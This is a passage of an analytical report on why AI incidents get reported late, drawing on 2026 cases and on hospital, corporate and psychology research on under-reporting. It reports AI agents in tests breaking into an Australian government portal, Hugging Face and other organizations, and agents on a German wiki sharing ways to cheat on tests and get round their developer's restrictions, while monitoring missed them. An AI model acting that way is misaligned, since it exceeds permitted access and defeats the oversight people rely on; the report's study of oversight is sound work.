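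They also don't show how far up the company the news had gone. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company formally told the government, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The security team had known for about three weeks by then. If Altman hadn't heard, escalation inside OpenAI was slow. If he had, he could have told Marles in person or had someone else notify the Australian government.

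OpenAI mostly apologized when it explained the incident at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company admitted handling the incident badly. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests. According to Infobae, he said this allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours.

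The New South Wales example deserves some caution. Real-time monitoring can help a company notice an incident sooner, but it can't explain why a company that has already noticed one tells the victim in two days rather than 29. Something else would also have had to change, such as the rule on when to notify or the amount of attention on OpenAI. If Kwon meant the access to the state's crime statistics bureau, which OpenAI had dated to June and found in August, the 48 hours cannot have started when the access occurred.

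Altman's remarks also cover more than one cause. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that he acknowledged "problems with protocols" to Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese. Lidovky.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila 53 obrázků uživatelů bez vědomí firmy, na stažení souborů pracuje* reports that he admitted OpenAI had been slower than it wished in both reviewing and disclosing incidents. Slow review lengthens the detection gap and slow disclosure lengthens the delay that follows, and problems with protocols could have caused either.

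#### The delay at the other end

Part of the delay in informing Australia's leaders arose within the Australian government. OpenAI had emailed an address where the public can report security flaws, and Services Australia staff checked it once a day. They opened the email on the afternoon of Friday, September 11, almost 36 hours after it arrived. On Monday, after the weekend, the agency's cybersecurity staff began checking whether the flaw was real, and they confirmed it on Tuesday, September 15. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that the agency that day told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence service, and first contacted OpenAI for details a week later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

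OpenAI's message reached Services Australia by a route that nobody watched closely. The agency's security operations centre works around the clock, so the slow start had little to do with staffing. OpenAI had also described the problem as a "security vulnerability", although it explained that one of its models had found and used it. The agency's head of information security then warned his colleagues about "a potential vulnerability", and the team began working to confirm that the flaw existed. A phone call saying that an AI agent had been inside the portal might have reached the prime minister sooner. Something similar had happened at OpenAI in July, when responders dealt promptly with a software flaw but the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand what the agents were doing.

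Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*) and commissioned a rapid review of the incident. On November 10 the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Infobae makes the stronger claim that companies will have to report out-of-control models immediately, but the government has not yet set a deadline. According to HeadTopics, companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties.

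The Australian government did not release the review's findings, so anything the review found about OpenAI's 29-day delay remains private. The tabled emails reveal much more about the government than about OpenAI. For instance, they show that government staff worried the company might announce the breach before ministers were ready to.

### The German wiki

From May, agents posted for about two months on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming, where they shared ways to cheat on tests and get round OpenAI's restrictions. In late August, two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 of the agents' edits while searching the web for signs of such behaviour, according to TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*. Reuters published the story on September 4, and OpenAI confirmed the incident afterwards.

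OpenAI's statement did not say when the company learned of the activity. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. Nolan, describing the researchers' report, writes that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to known OpenAI web addresses came to the site. The researchers took this to mean that OpenAI employees had probably found the activity and shut it down. If it began in May and lasted two months, those visits happened in about July, and somebody at OpenAI may have known for closer to two months than a few weeks. This evidence is circumstantial, and nobody outside the company can check it against OpenAI's records.

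An early date would also matter for the Hugging Face case. TNW points out that the wiki agents behaved much like the agents in that later incident, so anyone who knew about the wiki in early July had a precedent for the message board that OpenAI's leaders failed to understand. It is not known whether anyone who knew was in contact with those leaders.

The employees also alleged that OpenAI executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI reportedly denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, which could be true even if executives who are not lawyers had done so. But the employees are anonymous, no outsider has tested their account, and Nolan's article does not describe the pressure. It could have been as mild as an instruction to leave press statements to the communications department or as serious as a threat to somebody's job.

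If the employees are right, the delay arose at the last step, telling the public. Staff had noticed the agents, and executives knew about them, so misunderstanding among junior staff can't explain why the public didn't hear. The pressure would help explain why employees didn't tell outsiders sooner, which would have been whistleblowing or close to it, but it wouldn't show that anyone had been afraid to report internally. Even if the employees are wrong about the pressure, the abrupt end of the activity suggests that somebody who could stop the agents had heard about them.

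OpenAI's defence was that the wiki incident was an instance of misalignment, similar to others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for when to disclose such behaviour. In effect, the company claimed that it had recognised the event but had no duty to announce it. That claim has some support. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these events, which agrees with the reading of the state definitions above. The European Commission, however, confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, though it wouldn't say when. A report from before September 4 would mean that OpenAI had told a regulator but not the public, and a later one would suggest that press coverage had pushed it to report.

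A lack of rules doesn't explain all of the delay. After the Hugging Face incident, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says the company refused to answer. If it already knew about the wiki, it didn't need an industry standard to recognise it as a similar case. The wiki's moderators also had an interest in hearing from OpenAI, because they had been deleting the agents' pages since June. Neither Nolan nor TNW mentions any message from OpenAI to them.

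Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that, less than two weeks after the Reuters story, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports of concerning model behaviour, and began to roll out a new internal process for reporting safety issues. OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which its technical report mentions, so the new process doesn't imply that employees previously had no way to report issues. But in the technical report OpenAI also promises to define which kinds of misaligned behaviour staff must escalate, so the old plan probably left much of that judgement to them.

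### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic appears to have detected its incidents late but disclosed them fairly quickly. According to TNW, it found them by auditing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's first incident became public. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the incidents on July 30 and that the tests dated back to April. OpenAI had announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. If the audit began after that, Anthropic told the public within nine days of starting to look. The earliest case could have gone undetected for about three months.

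Given that timing, executives had little time to withhold the audit's findings. The timing is consistent with Anthropic having had no reason to think its test environments were leaking, or not having checked. Anthropic has since searched more widely. At the October hearing, its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face incident and found no similar cases on Australian sites. This is the company's own account, but it does give the size of the search.

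Automated alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19 brought OpenAI's responders to the agents' activity, and the last led them to discover that the agents had broken into Hugging Face. TNW's conclusion, drawn from the wiki and Anthropic's audit, that neither company has ever caught an agent breakout by automated detection is therefore too strong. Nobody stopped the test in response to the June alert, and the later alerts came too late to prevent the break-in. Better monitoring alone, the remedy TNW's conclusion suggests, would not have changed the June decision to let the test continue.

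Lidovky.cz reports that Meta also disclosed a similar incident after July, but does not give the date Meta's staff first noticed it. Without that date, nobody can tell how long Meta took to notice the incident and how long it then took to disclose it.

Anthropic's record has the same problem on a smaller scale. An audit can find a run that went wrong in April, but it can't show whether an engineer noticed something odd at the time and didn't report it.

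## How can researchers tell misunderstanding from unwillingness?

If an engineer notices something odd and tells nobody, his silence looks the same to others whether he misread the event or understood it and preferred to keep quiet. Most research on late reporting relies on asking people like him what stopped them, but he may not know, or he may have good reasons not to say. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by testing what staff know, running experiments, comparing reports with other records of the same events and, after a disaster, reading the company's files.

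### Asking staff what stops them

Archer and colleagues reviewed health care studies to count the factors that make staff more or less likely to report. Three of them read every study and marked each passage about such a factor. They grouped the passages into concepts and the concepts into nine categories, then counted mentions, including those where a study had looked for an effect and found none. They left out studies that recorded only staff opinions of a reporting system, without linking those opinions to whether staff reported.

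| Category | Mentions as a barrier | Mentions as a help | Mentions of no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of adverse consequences | 161 | 13 | 12 |
| Process and systems of reporting | 110 | 75 | 7 |
| Characteristics of the incident | 92 | 55 | 2 |
| Characteristics of the individual | 89 | 41 | 43 |
| Knowledge and skills | 84 | 36 | 15 |
| Work environment | 80 | 18 | 10 |
| Organisational factors | 76 | 97 | 22 |
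| Team factors | 33 | 20 | 3 |
| Professional ethics | 23 | 17 | 4 |
| Total | 748 | 372 | 118 |

The counts can't show how often hospital staff are unwilling rather than confused, even though fear has almost twice as many mentions as lack of knowledge. A paper that mentions the same barrier three times adds three to the total, and a study of eight people can add as much as a study of 2,185. Archer and colleagues also did not weight the studies by quality. Most of the studies were questionnaires, where people often choose from reasons the researcher thought of beforehand, so a reason that appears on every questionnaire will get many mentions.

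Archer and colleagues acknowledge that a high number of mentions may partly reflect what researchers have chosen to study. They still think the number probably has some relationship to a factor's effect on behaviour. They are probably right, but a loose relationship isn't enough to rank the causes.

The categories also don't correspond to the three families of cause. Of the 92 mentions of incident characteristics, 40 concern the level of harm. A nurse who doesn't report a mistake because the patient was unhurt may believe that the rules exempt her, or she may think that a report would be pointless. Of the 110 mentions of process and systems, 22 concern a lack of anonymity or confidentiality, which has more to do with fear than with how reports are filed. Of the 89 mentions of individual characteristics, 53 concern a low opinion of reporting, typically because people thought that it brought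 no improvement, which is a form of futility.

Archer and colleagues infer that individual characteristics have little impact and warn hospitals against spending much on them. But 12 of the 43 findings of no effect concern demographics such as age and gender, which no hospital would try to change. A hospital that followed the advice too literally might neglect staff's belief that reporting is futile.

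A more basic problem with surveys is that people can't cite misunderstanding as a barrier if they don't know they have misunderstood. The researcher who thought a web request was just an oddity doesn't remember failing to report an incident. Asked what stops her from reporting, she will think of her workload, or of a colleague who got into trouble. Only seven of the 748 barrier mentions concern an inability to recognise errors, which could mean that the problem is rare or that the people who have it don't know. Surveys are better at detecting ignorance that people are aware of, and 31 mentions concern uncertainty about what counts as an adverse event or a near miss.

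Archer and colleagues suggest checking their categories against behaviour, for instance by testing whether the most frightened staff file the fewest reports. This would be better than counting mentions, but it would still miss a cause that affects everyone equally, such as the family doctors' lack of time.

### Testing what staff know

In *Analyzing Performance Problems* (1970), the training specialists Robert Mager and Peter Pipe proposed asking whether a person could do the task if their life depended on it. If they could, they already have the skill, and a course won't fix whatever is stopping them.

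An AI lab could give its researchers twenty excerpts from real logs, some of which show incidents, and ask which ones they would report, to whom and how soon. It could then track what the same people report over the next six months. If someone does well on the test but reports none of the incidents they run into at work, the cause is something other than ignorance. The doctors in training whose reporting stayed low after a patient safety course come close to this pattern.

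The threat in Mager and Pipe's question causes a difficulty, because anyone whose life depended on reporting incidents would report everything. A fair test therefore has to include harmless oddities and count false alarms. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later adopted, separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from how readily the person says yes. With H for the share of real incidents that someone flags, F for the share of harmless events flagged, and z for the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, the two measures are:

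- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

If one researcher flags 60% of incidents and 10% of harmless events, and another flags 90% and 40%, they are equally good at distinguishing incidents from harmless events, because d′ is about 1.53 for both. They differ only in their threshold for flagging an event, which is 0.51 for the first and −0.51 for the second. The second looks far better if the company counts only the incidents she caught. Teaching the first researcher to recognise incidents may be a waste of time, but he might flag more of them if somebody told him that false alarms were welcome.

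An employee with a high threshold for reporting may sincerely believe that the rules require near-certainty, so the threshold alone doesn't prove he is unwilling to report. The company could test this by stating the rule, giving him a second set of excerpts and seeing whether his threshold changes. If it doesn't, he probably has some other reason for caution.

Tests also overstate how well people recognize incidents in practice. Someone taking a test knows that there are incidents to find, whereas a researcher at work may be looking for the reason a task failed. A good score shows that she knows the rule, but she could still fail to apply it when she is busy with something else. A bad score is more conclusive, because someone who can't identify an incident when prompted to look for one is unlikely to notice it while working.

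### Changing one detail of a story

In a vignette experiment, researchers give people a short story and ask what they would do. They randomly vary one or two details between readers, or show the same reader several versions. The story gives every reader the same facts about the event, so if people become less willing to report when the culprit is a friend, or when the last person who reported got a bad review, ignorance of those facts can't be the reason.

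For *Barriers to incident reporting in a healthcare system* (2002), Rebecca Lawton and Dianne Parker gave 315 doctors, nurses and midwives at three English hospital trusts nine short scenarios. In each, a member of staff followed a protocol, broke one or improvised where none existed, and the patient's outcome was good, poor or bad. Participants were more likely to say they would tell a senior colleague when somebody had broken a protocol, whatever happened to the patient. In general they were not very likely to say they would tell one, and doctors were especially reluctant. Participants knew what had happened in each scenario, so they hadn't failed to notice anything. But some may have thought that a bad outcome didn't need reporting if staff had followed the protocol correctly.

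A study would separate the causes better if it varied the rule as well as the consequences. The percentages below are invented and show the share of readers who say they would report an agent's escape from a sandbox the same day.

| | A stranger wrote the faulty settings | The reader wrote the faulty settings |
|---|---|---|
| Story doesn't mention a reporting rule | 60% | 30% |
| Story states the rule | 80% | 75% |

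With a stranger's settings, stating the rule adds 20 points, which is a fair measure of misunderstanding. When the reader has something to lose, stating it adds 45. The extra 25 points can't come from ignorance alone, since readers in both columns start out equally uninformed. A vague rule seems to give an excuse to people who would rather not report, which stating the rule clearly removes. A company with results like these should write a clearer rule even though many of its staff are unwilling to report.

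Psychologists have used similar stories to measure how much loyalty affects willingness to report, by changing who the culprit is. All such stories measure what people say they would do, and most people know which answer is respectable. The difference between two versions is easier to trust than the share of people who say they would report in either one, because the wish to look good raises both shares. But if nearly everyone says they would report in every version, there is little or no difference to measure.

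### Comparing reports with other records

The number of reports a company receives is the number of incidents multiplied by the share staff notice and the share of those they report. So a company can't tell from a low count alone whether few incidents happened, staff missed them, or staff noticed them but didn't report them.

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson, a specialist in organisational behaviour, studied drug errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals. She expected the better-led units to make fewer errors, but they had more recorded errors. She suspected that nurses in those units were more willing to talk about mistakes. A second researcher, who didn't know the error figures, observed and interviewed staff, and his account of how open each unit was fitted her explanation. The study covered only eight units and nobody knew the true error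 rates, so it doesn't prove that the better-led units were safer. But it does show that a manager who ranks units by recorded errors may punish those that report their mistakes honestly.

A unit that makes fewer errors can file more reports. If one unit makes ten errors and reports 80% of them, and another makes twenty and reports 30%, the first files eight reports and the second files six. Likewise, an AI lab that logged forty sandbox incidents last year may be better run than a rival that logged three, but nobody can tell without a separate count of the incidents that occurred.

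Hospitals get a separate count of incidents from chart review, in which trained reviewers read patients' notes for things that went wrong. Sari and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital*, compared chart review with staff reports for 1,006 admissions to one English hospital. The reviewers found 303 incidents. Staff had reported 33 of those (11%) and another 21 that the reviewers had missed. Archer and colleagues quote American estimates that 50% to 96% of incidents go unreported. The range is wide, probably in large part because researchers differed in what they counted as an incident.

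A low share doesn't show why people stayed silent, but the notes often contain a clue. If a nurse recorded finding a patient on the floor but didn't file an incident report, she noticed the fall and probably wasn't trying to hide it. She may have thought the note was enough, expected a report to achieve nothing, or run out of time.

AI labs could learn even more from their records, because network logs capture an agent's connections whether or not staff are open about them. Edmondson's error counts came partly from what nurses told the investigators, so openness could raise them. A lab that audits old test runs, as Anthropic did, could search staff messages from the week of each breach it finds. A message like "weird, it reached the internet" would show who had noticed and when. It would also suggest that the author was not afraid to mention it to colleagues, at least informally.

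A lab could also stage incidents. Security teams already send staff fake phishing emails to see who reports them, and a lab could similarly plant a harmless fake breach in the logs of an ordinary test. It would then know when the event happened, who opened the log and how long the report took. The obvious risk is that researchers who discover the practice will trust the lab less, and they may start to treat real incidents as drills.

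### Two causes at General Motors

In February 2014 General Motors recalled about 700,000 small cars, a total that passed two million by March, because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position, stalling the engine and sometimes causing the front airbags to fail. GM's engineers had known for about a decade that the switch slipped. By September 2015 the company had acknowledged 15 deaths.

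GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why its ignition switch recall had taken so long. His team held more than 350 interviews with over 230 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. Valukas told the Senate that the team checked employees' claims against other witnesses and more than 41 million documents (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). He concluded that the engineers had misclassified the problem and that the company had failed to act once people understood it better. He could reach both conclusions because he tracked what people knew from year to year.

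In 2004 and 2005, GM's engineers knew that the cars stalled but didn't class this as a safety issue, and they didn't realise that a slipped switch turned off the airbags. Their behaviour fits this account. They took possible fixes through committees and argued about whether each was worth the money. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a notice GM sent to dealers in February 2005, which mentioned the potential for a "stall" and advised that customers take unnecessary items off their key rings. People who thought they were hiding a deadly defect probably wouldn't have written to every dealer about it, but they might have if they thought it was only a nuisance.

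By 2011, GM's staff knew that airbags were failing in a pattern and that the switch might be to blame. The company's outside lawyers had warned that it might have to pay punitive damages. If misunderstanding had been the only cause of delay, the investigation should have sped up then, but it languished. In 2013 an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took some switches apart and showed that GM had changed the design, and GM took another ten months to recall the car. This is Mager and Pipe's question in another form, since the staff now had the knowledge they had lacked and the company still didn't act.

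Valukas also singled out one engineer, who had approved a switch that fell below GM's own specification. In 2006 he authorised a stronger one without changing the part number, and he later told GM's safety investigators that he had never changed the switch. As a result, the investigators could not understand for years why newer cars had fewer airbag failures. Researchers surveying the department in 2010 would have recorded a real lack of knowledge but missed the concealment that caused it.

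A document in a company's files doesn't prove that the relevant people read it. A 2007 police report suggested a link between the switch and the airbags, and GM had a copy. But according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014), Valukas found that the lawyers and engineers working on the airbag cases learned of the police report only a few months before he issued his own. He didn't treat GM's possession of the document as evidence that those people had ignored it.

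The consumer group Center for Auto Safety (2014) thought Valukas had been far too ready to believe the engineers. It wrote to him that GM had lost a court case over stalling in the 1970s, and that in May 2004 a committee of GM managers had approved a safety recall of two other models because they could stall. The person who submitted the paperwork for that recall also appears repeatedly in Valukas's account of the Cobalt, one of the cars with the faulty switch. So at least some people at GM knew in 2004 that a stall could be a safety defect, the same year the Cobalt engineers decided otherwise.

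This is a good objection to the claim that GM as a company didn't know. It is a weaker objection to the claim that individual engineers didn't know, because they may never have heard of the other recall. Valukas wrote that staff had held their view of stalls at the time and repeated it when he interviewed them. The interviews are poor evidence, because by 2014 everyone had a reason to say this. The classification in GM's records from 2004 is better evidence, because nobody was defending themselves over the deaths yet.

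Prosecutors later took a harsher view of the final period. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (2015), investigators, some supervisors and some company lawyers knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable airbags. Federal rules gave GM five days to tell the regulator, but it took about 20 months. Some staff kept the investigation outside the normal recall process until GM could "fully package, present, explain, and handle" the problem. On this account, the lack of urgency Valukas had described was partly a choice. The prosecutors' findings are compatible with his timeline, and he had left it to officials and the courts to judge whether anyone was culpable.

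### When people would rather not know

"I did not know" is the safest thing to say after an incident, because someone who admits that he recognised a danger and kept quiet can expect trouble, while someone who didn't recognise it can expect a training course. A just culture, in which a company punishes recklessness but not honest error, makes that answer safer still. Fortune (2014) reported that the GM engineer who had approved the switch said he didn't recall warranty reports about stalling, although there was evidence that he had received them. Researchers can't tell from his statement whether he was lying or had forgotten.

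People can also make the excuse true by avoiding the facts. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang tested this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). In the plain version, participants chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. Fourteen of 19 chose the equal split. In the other version, participants still chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, but couldn't see which choice was better for the stranger. They could click a button to find out for free, and 14 of 32 didn't. For 16 of the 32, the hidden amounts were the same as in the plain version, and only six of those 16 chose the equal split.

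Many people were generous as long as they couldn't avoid knowing what their choice did to somebody else. The experiment was small and the sums were trivial, but *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) pooled later experiments of this kind and found that about 40% of participants avoided the information. A researcher with an unread alert about her own test is in a similar position. If she opens it, she may have to stop the test and explain herself, whereas if she leaves it unread, she hasn't failed to report anything she knew about. Her professional duty to look might make her more careful than a student in a laboratory, but she also has much more at stake than the student does.

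Some GM employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any, according to Valukas's report as quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. The people in the room still learned what was discussed, but they left no notes that could later prove it or inform colleagues who had missed the meeting.

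In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness, or deliberate ignorance, requires a person to believe that a fact is very probably true and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Investigators in a lab could look for the same two things. An engineer who writes "let's not dig into that one until after the launch" shows both, while one who never opened an automated alert among 300 others shows neither.

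Several of the methods above can't detect this kind of ignorance. A vignette tells an employee the fact she might have avoided learning at work. A knowledge test measures whether she can recognise an incident, not whether she looked for one. In a survey, she can truthfully say she didn't know.

Experiments can separate misunderstanding from unwillingness by letting people choose whether to learn something and varying the consequences of finding out. A lab could send two randomly chosen groups of researchers the same kind of alert, with the details one click away. It would tell one group that a confirmed breach will pause their test, and the other that their test will continue while someone else investigates. Confusion and overwork should affect both groups equally, so if the first group opens far fewer alerts, its members are probably avoiding the information.

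A lab that didn't want to run an experiment could learn something from its access records. If a researcher opens alerts about other teams' tests within an hour but leaves alerts about her own for days, being busy can't fully explain the delay. She may have an innocent reason, such as believing she already knows why her own tests go wrong, so the comparison only justifies asking her. Investigators could also offer an amnesty before they ask. If people who had claimed ignorance then change their account, they probably made the original claim at least partly to avoid punishment. People who avoided looking will have nothing new to confess, so an amnesty is much better at exposing false claims of ignorance than at exposing avoidance.

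### What anyone has measured inside AI labs

There is little data on this from AI companies, and most of it comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to raise concerns. After interviewing current and former employees of leading AI companies, AIWI reported in 2025 that many of them didn't know, understand or trust their company's internal channels. These are three separate problems, and AIWI gave no figures for how common each one was.

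One interviewee's answer shows how hard it would be to separate misunderstanding from unwillingness. This person knew little about the company's whistleblowing procedures and felt uncomfortable asking about them. A survey would record a lack of knowledge, but the person lacks it because asking feels risky. An annual notice to all staff would fix that better than a promise of protection. Another interviewee expected subtle consequences, rather than dismissal, for using the official channels. Both were talking about whistleblowing, and people might feel quite differently about sending the security team a strange log entry.

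AIWI has since developed a survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its topics include awareness of concerns that staff could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and the channels for disclosure. It should therefore at least distinguish staff who don't know how to report a concern from those who are afraid to. In June 2026 AIWI was still inviting responses and promising a report, but no results appear to be public as of December 2026.

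When the survey results come out, readers will need to consider who might have responded. AIWI promises anonymity and makes every question optional, including the employer's name. To keep out impostors, it relies on how it recruits people, questions about trivia only insiders would know, and checks for contradictory answers. These are sensible precautions, but AIWI can't fully verify anyone's identity without giving up anonymity. It also says it collects no metadata, but then says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. It may be using "metadata" in two different senses, but the apparent contradiction might deter nervous employees from responding.

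The people most likely to answer the survey have a concern and have heard of AIWI. Someone who has never recognised an incident has little reason to answer a whistleblowing organisation's questions, so the survey will probably understate misunderstanding. The most frightened staff may stay away too. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, describes how OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. Koch works for AIWI, so he isn't a neutral witness. Still, an OpenAI employee who followed the news that month could well have decided not to discuss her employer with an outside group, however good its encryption. With both groups missing, it is hard to say whether the results would lean towards fear or confusion.

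On-the-record interviews have a similar problem. Palisade Research, another nonprofit, filmed 22 current and former employees of AI labs and has published 12 of the interviews. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade acknowledges it found people through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. Safety staff are the employees least likely to mistake an incident for an oddity.

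Researchers can't use collections of whistleblower cases to tell misunderstanding from unwillingness, because everyone in them spoke up. AIWI has published 22 cases from AI and large technology companies, six involving named people and sixteen involving anonymous sources. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases from 15 industries, dating from 1978 to 2020. These collections can help researchers learn what moves people to report and what happens to them afterwards. To learn why others stayed silent, researchers would need to find colleagues who saw the same events and didn't report them.

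In a survey by Movchan Agency, 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky, according to Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*. The wording combines the silence and its cause in one statement, so a worker who kept quiet because she wasn't sure the problem mattered has no accurate way to answer. The figure therefore can't be compared with any measure of misunderstanding, and it covers doubts about a product's accuracy as well as safety.

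Researchers need to ask staff as well as companies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) included 16 questions on whistleblowing policies in a survey it sent to AI companies. A company can report accurately what its policy contains, but its managers may be wrong about how staff see it. HRreview's *Workers 'staying silent' over harmful AI errors for fear of retaliation* describes a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at firms in general. In that survey, 90% of the executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI, but three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour internally.

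A lab could avoid much of the selection problem because it has a complete list of its staff. It could show a random sample of them real log excerpts and ask what they would do and what they did the last time they saw something similar. Staff would answer honestly only if they believed the lab couldn't trace their answers to them, so an outside body would probably have to hold the data.

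## How often is misunderstanding the cause, and does training help?

Researchers find misunderstanding wherever they look for it, but no study shows what share of late reports it causes. Most of the evidence comes from nurses and doctors, and it often lumps three problems together. Some staff don't know they have a duty to report. Some know about the duty but not where to send a report. Others know both but don't recognise an event as reportable.

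An employer can tell staff that they must report incidents in one clear sentence of policy, and can show them how by putting a link where everyone will see it. It is harder to help staff recognize which events they should report. Failure to recognize them is probably the main kind of misunderstanding in AI labs, where the events are often new.

### Not knowing the duty or the route

*Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* (Smit and Peddle, 2025) reviewed 16 studies of how hospital nurses see incident reporting. In one study, 65% of nurses were unsure whether they had to report incidents. In an Ethiopian study, 43% didn't know where to find the form or how to submit it. Only 40% of nurses in an Italian study knew about the online reporting system, while 95% in an Iranian study knew that a system existed. Such large differences suggest that whether nurses know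 how to report depends mainly on whether their hospital has told them.

One public hospital in Lampung, Indonesia, seems to have told very few of its nurses how to report safety incidents. Its accreditation required a working reporting system, but it had no reports on record for three years. Pramesona, Sukohar and colleagues (2023) interviewed 15 of its nurses for *A qualitative study of the reasons for low patient safety incident reporting*. One had worked there for more than three years without hearing of any training on reporting. Another said that the safety committee had briefed only one person in each unit, who passed nothing on.

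These nurses lacked information, but they faced other obstacles too. The nurse who said she didn't know where to report an incident also said she had kept quiet about incidents she had caused, because reporting them would embarrass her. A poster explaining how to report would not have changed that. Three nurses said they had reported incidents and got a slow response or none, yet the hospital had no reports. Perhaps they thought telling a superior counted as reporting, and the superior did nothing further. A researcher at an AI lab could easily make the same mistake by assuming that mentioning a sandbox escape in her team's chat counts as a report.

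For *Factors contributing to under-reporting of patient safety incidents in Indonesia*, Dhamanti, Leggat and colleagues (2022) asked 25 leaders at nine organisations about the causes of under-reporting. One hospital informant said that health workers didn't understand which incidents they should report. But only nine of the 25 leaders worked in hospitals, so much of the study covers what officials and independent bodies believe about staff at other organisations. The leaders also mentioned blame, doubts about confidentiality and the lack of any reply to reports.

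Telling people about reporting doesn't guarantee that they learn how to do it, because a lecture can explain why reporting matters without showing how to fill in the form. *Incident reporting among physicians‐in‐training in Japan* analyses national survey responses from 6,164 trainee doctors. Of these, 5,376 had attended a lecture on patient safety at their hospital and 3,864 didn't know how to submit a report, so many must have attended a lecture and still not known how.

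People who learn how to report incidents may also just run into other obstacles. In *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents’ experience with and barriers to incident reporting*, trainees who hadn't reported an incident were less familiar with the system and hadn't seen senior doctors use it. Those who had reported complained more about the time it took and the lack of feedback.

### Knowing how to report only one thing

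In *When Technology Isn't Enough*, Bach, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) collected 208 survey responses from staff in two countries at DNV, a risk-management company based in Norway, and interviewed 30 employees. Incident reporting was among the highest-scoring topics in the survey. In the interviews, though, most people had only ever reported phishing, which they could do in one click. They were unsure how to report any other kind of incident or what would be worth reporting. If DNV had run only the survey, it could have concluded that reporting was one of its strengths.

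Phishing is the only threat the company gives staff regular practice in spotting. It sends them fake phishing emails of varying difficulty, and their email program has a button for reporting suspicious ones. The practice made some employees so alert that they reported the survey invitation. This looks more like a failure of recognition than of willingness to report, because interviewees generally said they would feel comfortable reporting an incident. However, the interviewers were from their own company's project, which gave them some reason to say this.

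Hospital nurses have similar trouble with borderline cases. In a Jordanian study that Smit and Peddle reviewed, 47% of nurses weren't confident about what counts as a medication error, and about half thought they only had to report serious errors. Some nurses in other studies saw near misses as a routine part of the job.

### High awareness and middling reporting in Jordan

*Awareness of reporting practices and barriers to incident reporting among nurses* (Oweidat, Al-Mugheed and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 308 nurses at 15 Jordanian hospitals that seems to show the opposite problem. About 95% knew their hospital had a reporting system, but the nurses' ratings of how often they reported incidents averaged only 2.23 out of 4. About half said they worried about disciplinary action, and nearly as many agreed that junior staff are often blamed unfairly. A manager could conclude from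 these results that the nurses needed reassurance rather than information.

The nurses were less well informed than the study suggests. It describes their average awareness score of 7.3 as 94.8% of the maximum, but the scale runs from 5 to 10, so 7.3 is near the middle. The 94.8% is the share of nurses who knew that a reporting system existed. About seven in ten knew how to get the form, and nearly half agreed that they didn't know whose responsibility it was to report.

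The survey also asked nurses how often they reported particular events and how often they thought they should. For a pressure sore that developed in hospital, 53% said they should always report it and 25% said they always did. At least 28% therefore believed they should always report it but sometimes didn't, and ignorance of the duty can't explain those lapses. The other 47% didn't think they should always report it, which could mean that they misunderstood the rule or disagreed with it. Both groups look large, although the figures are approximate because the paper's counts and percentages don't always match.

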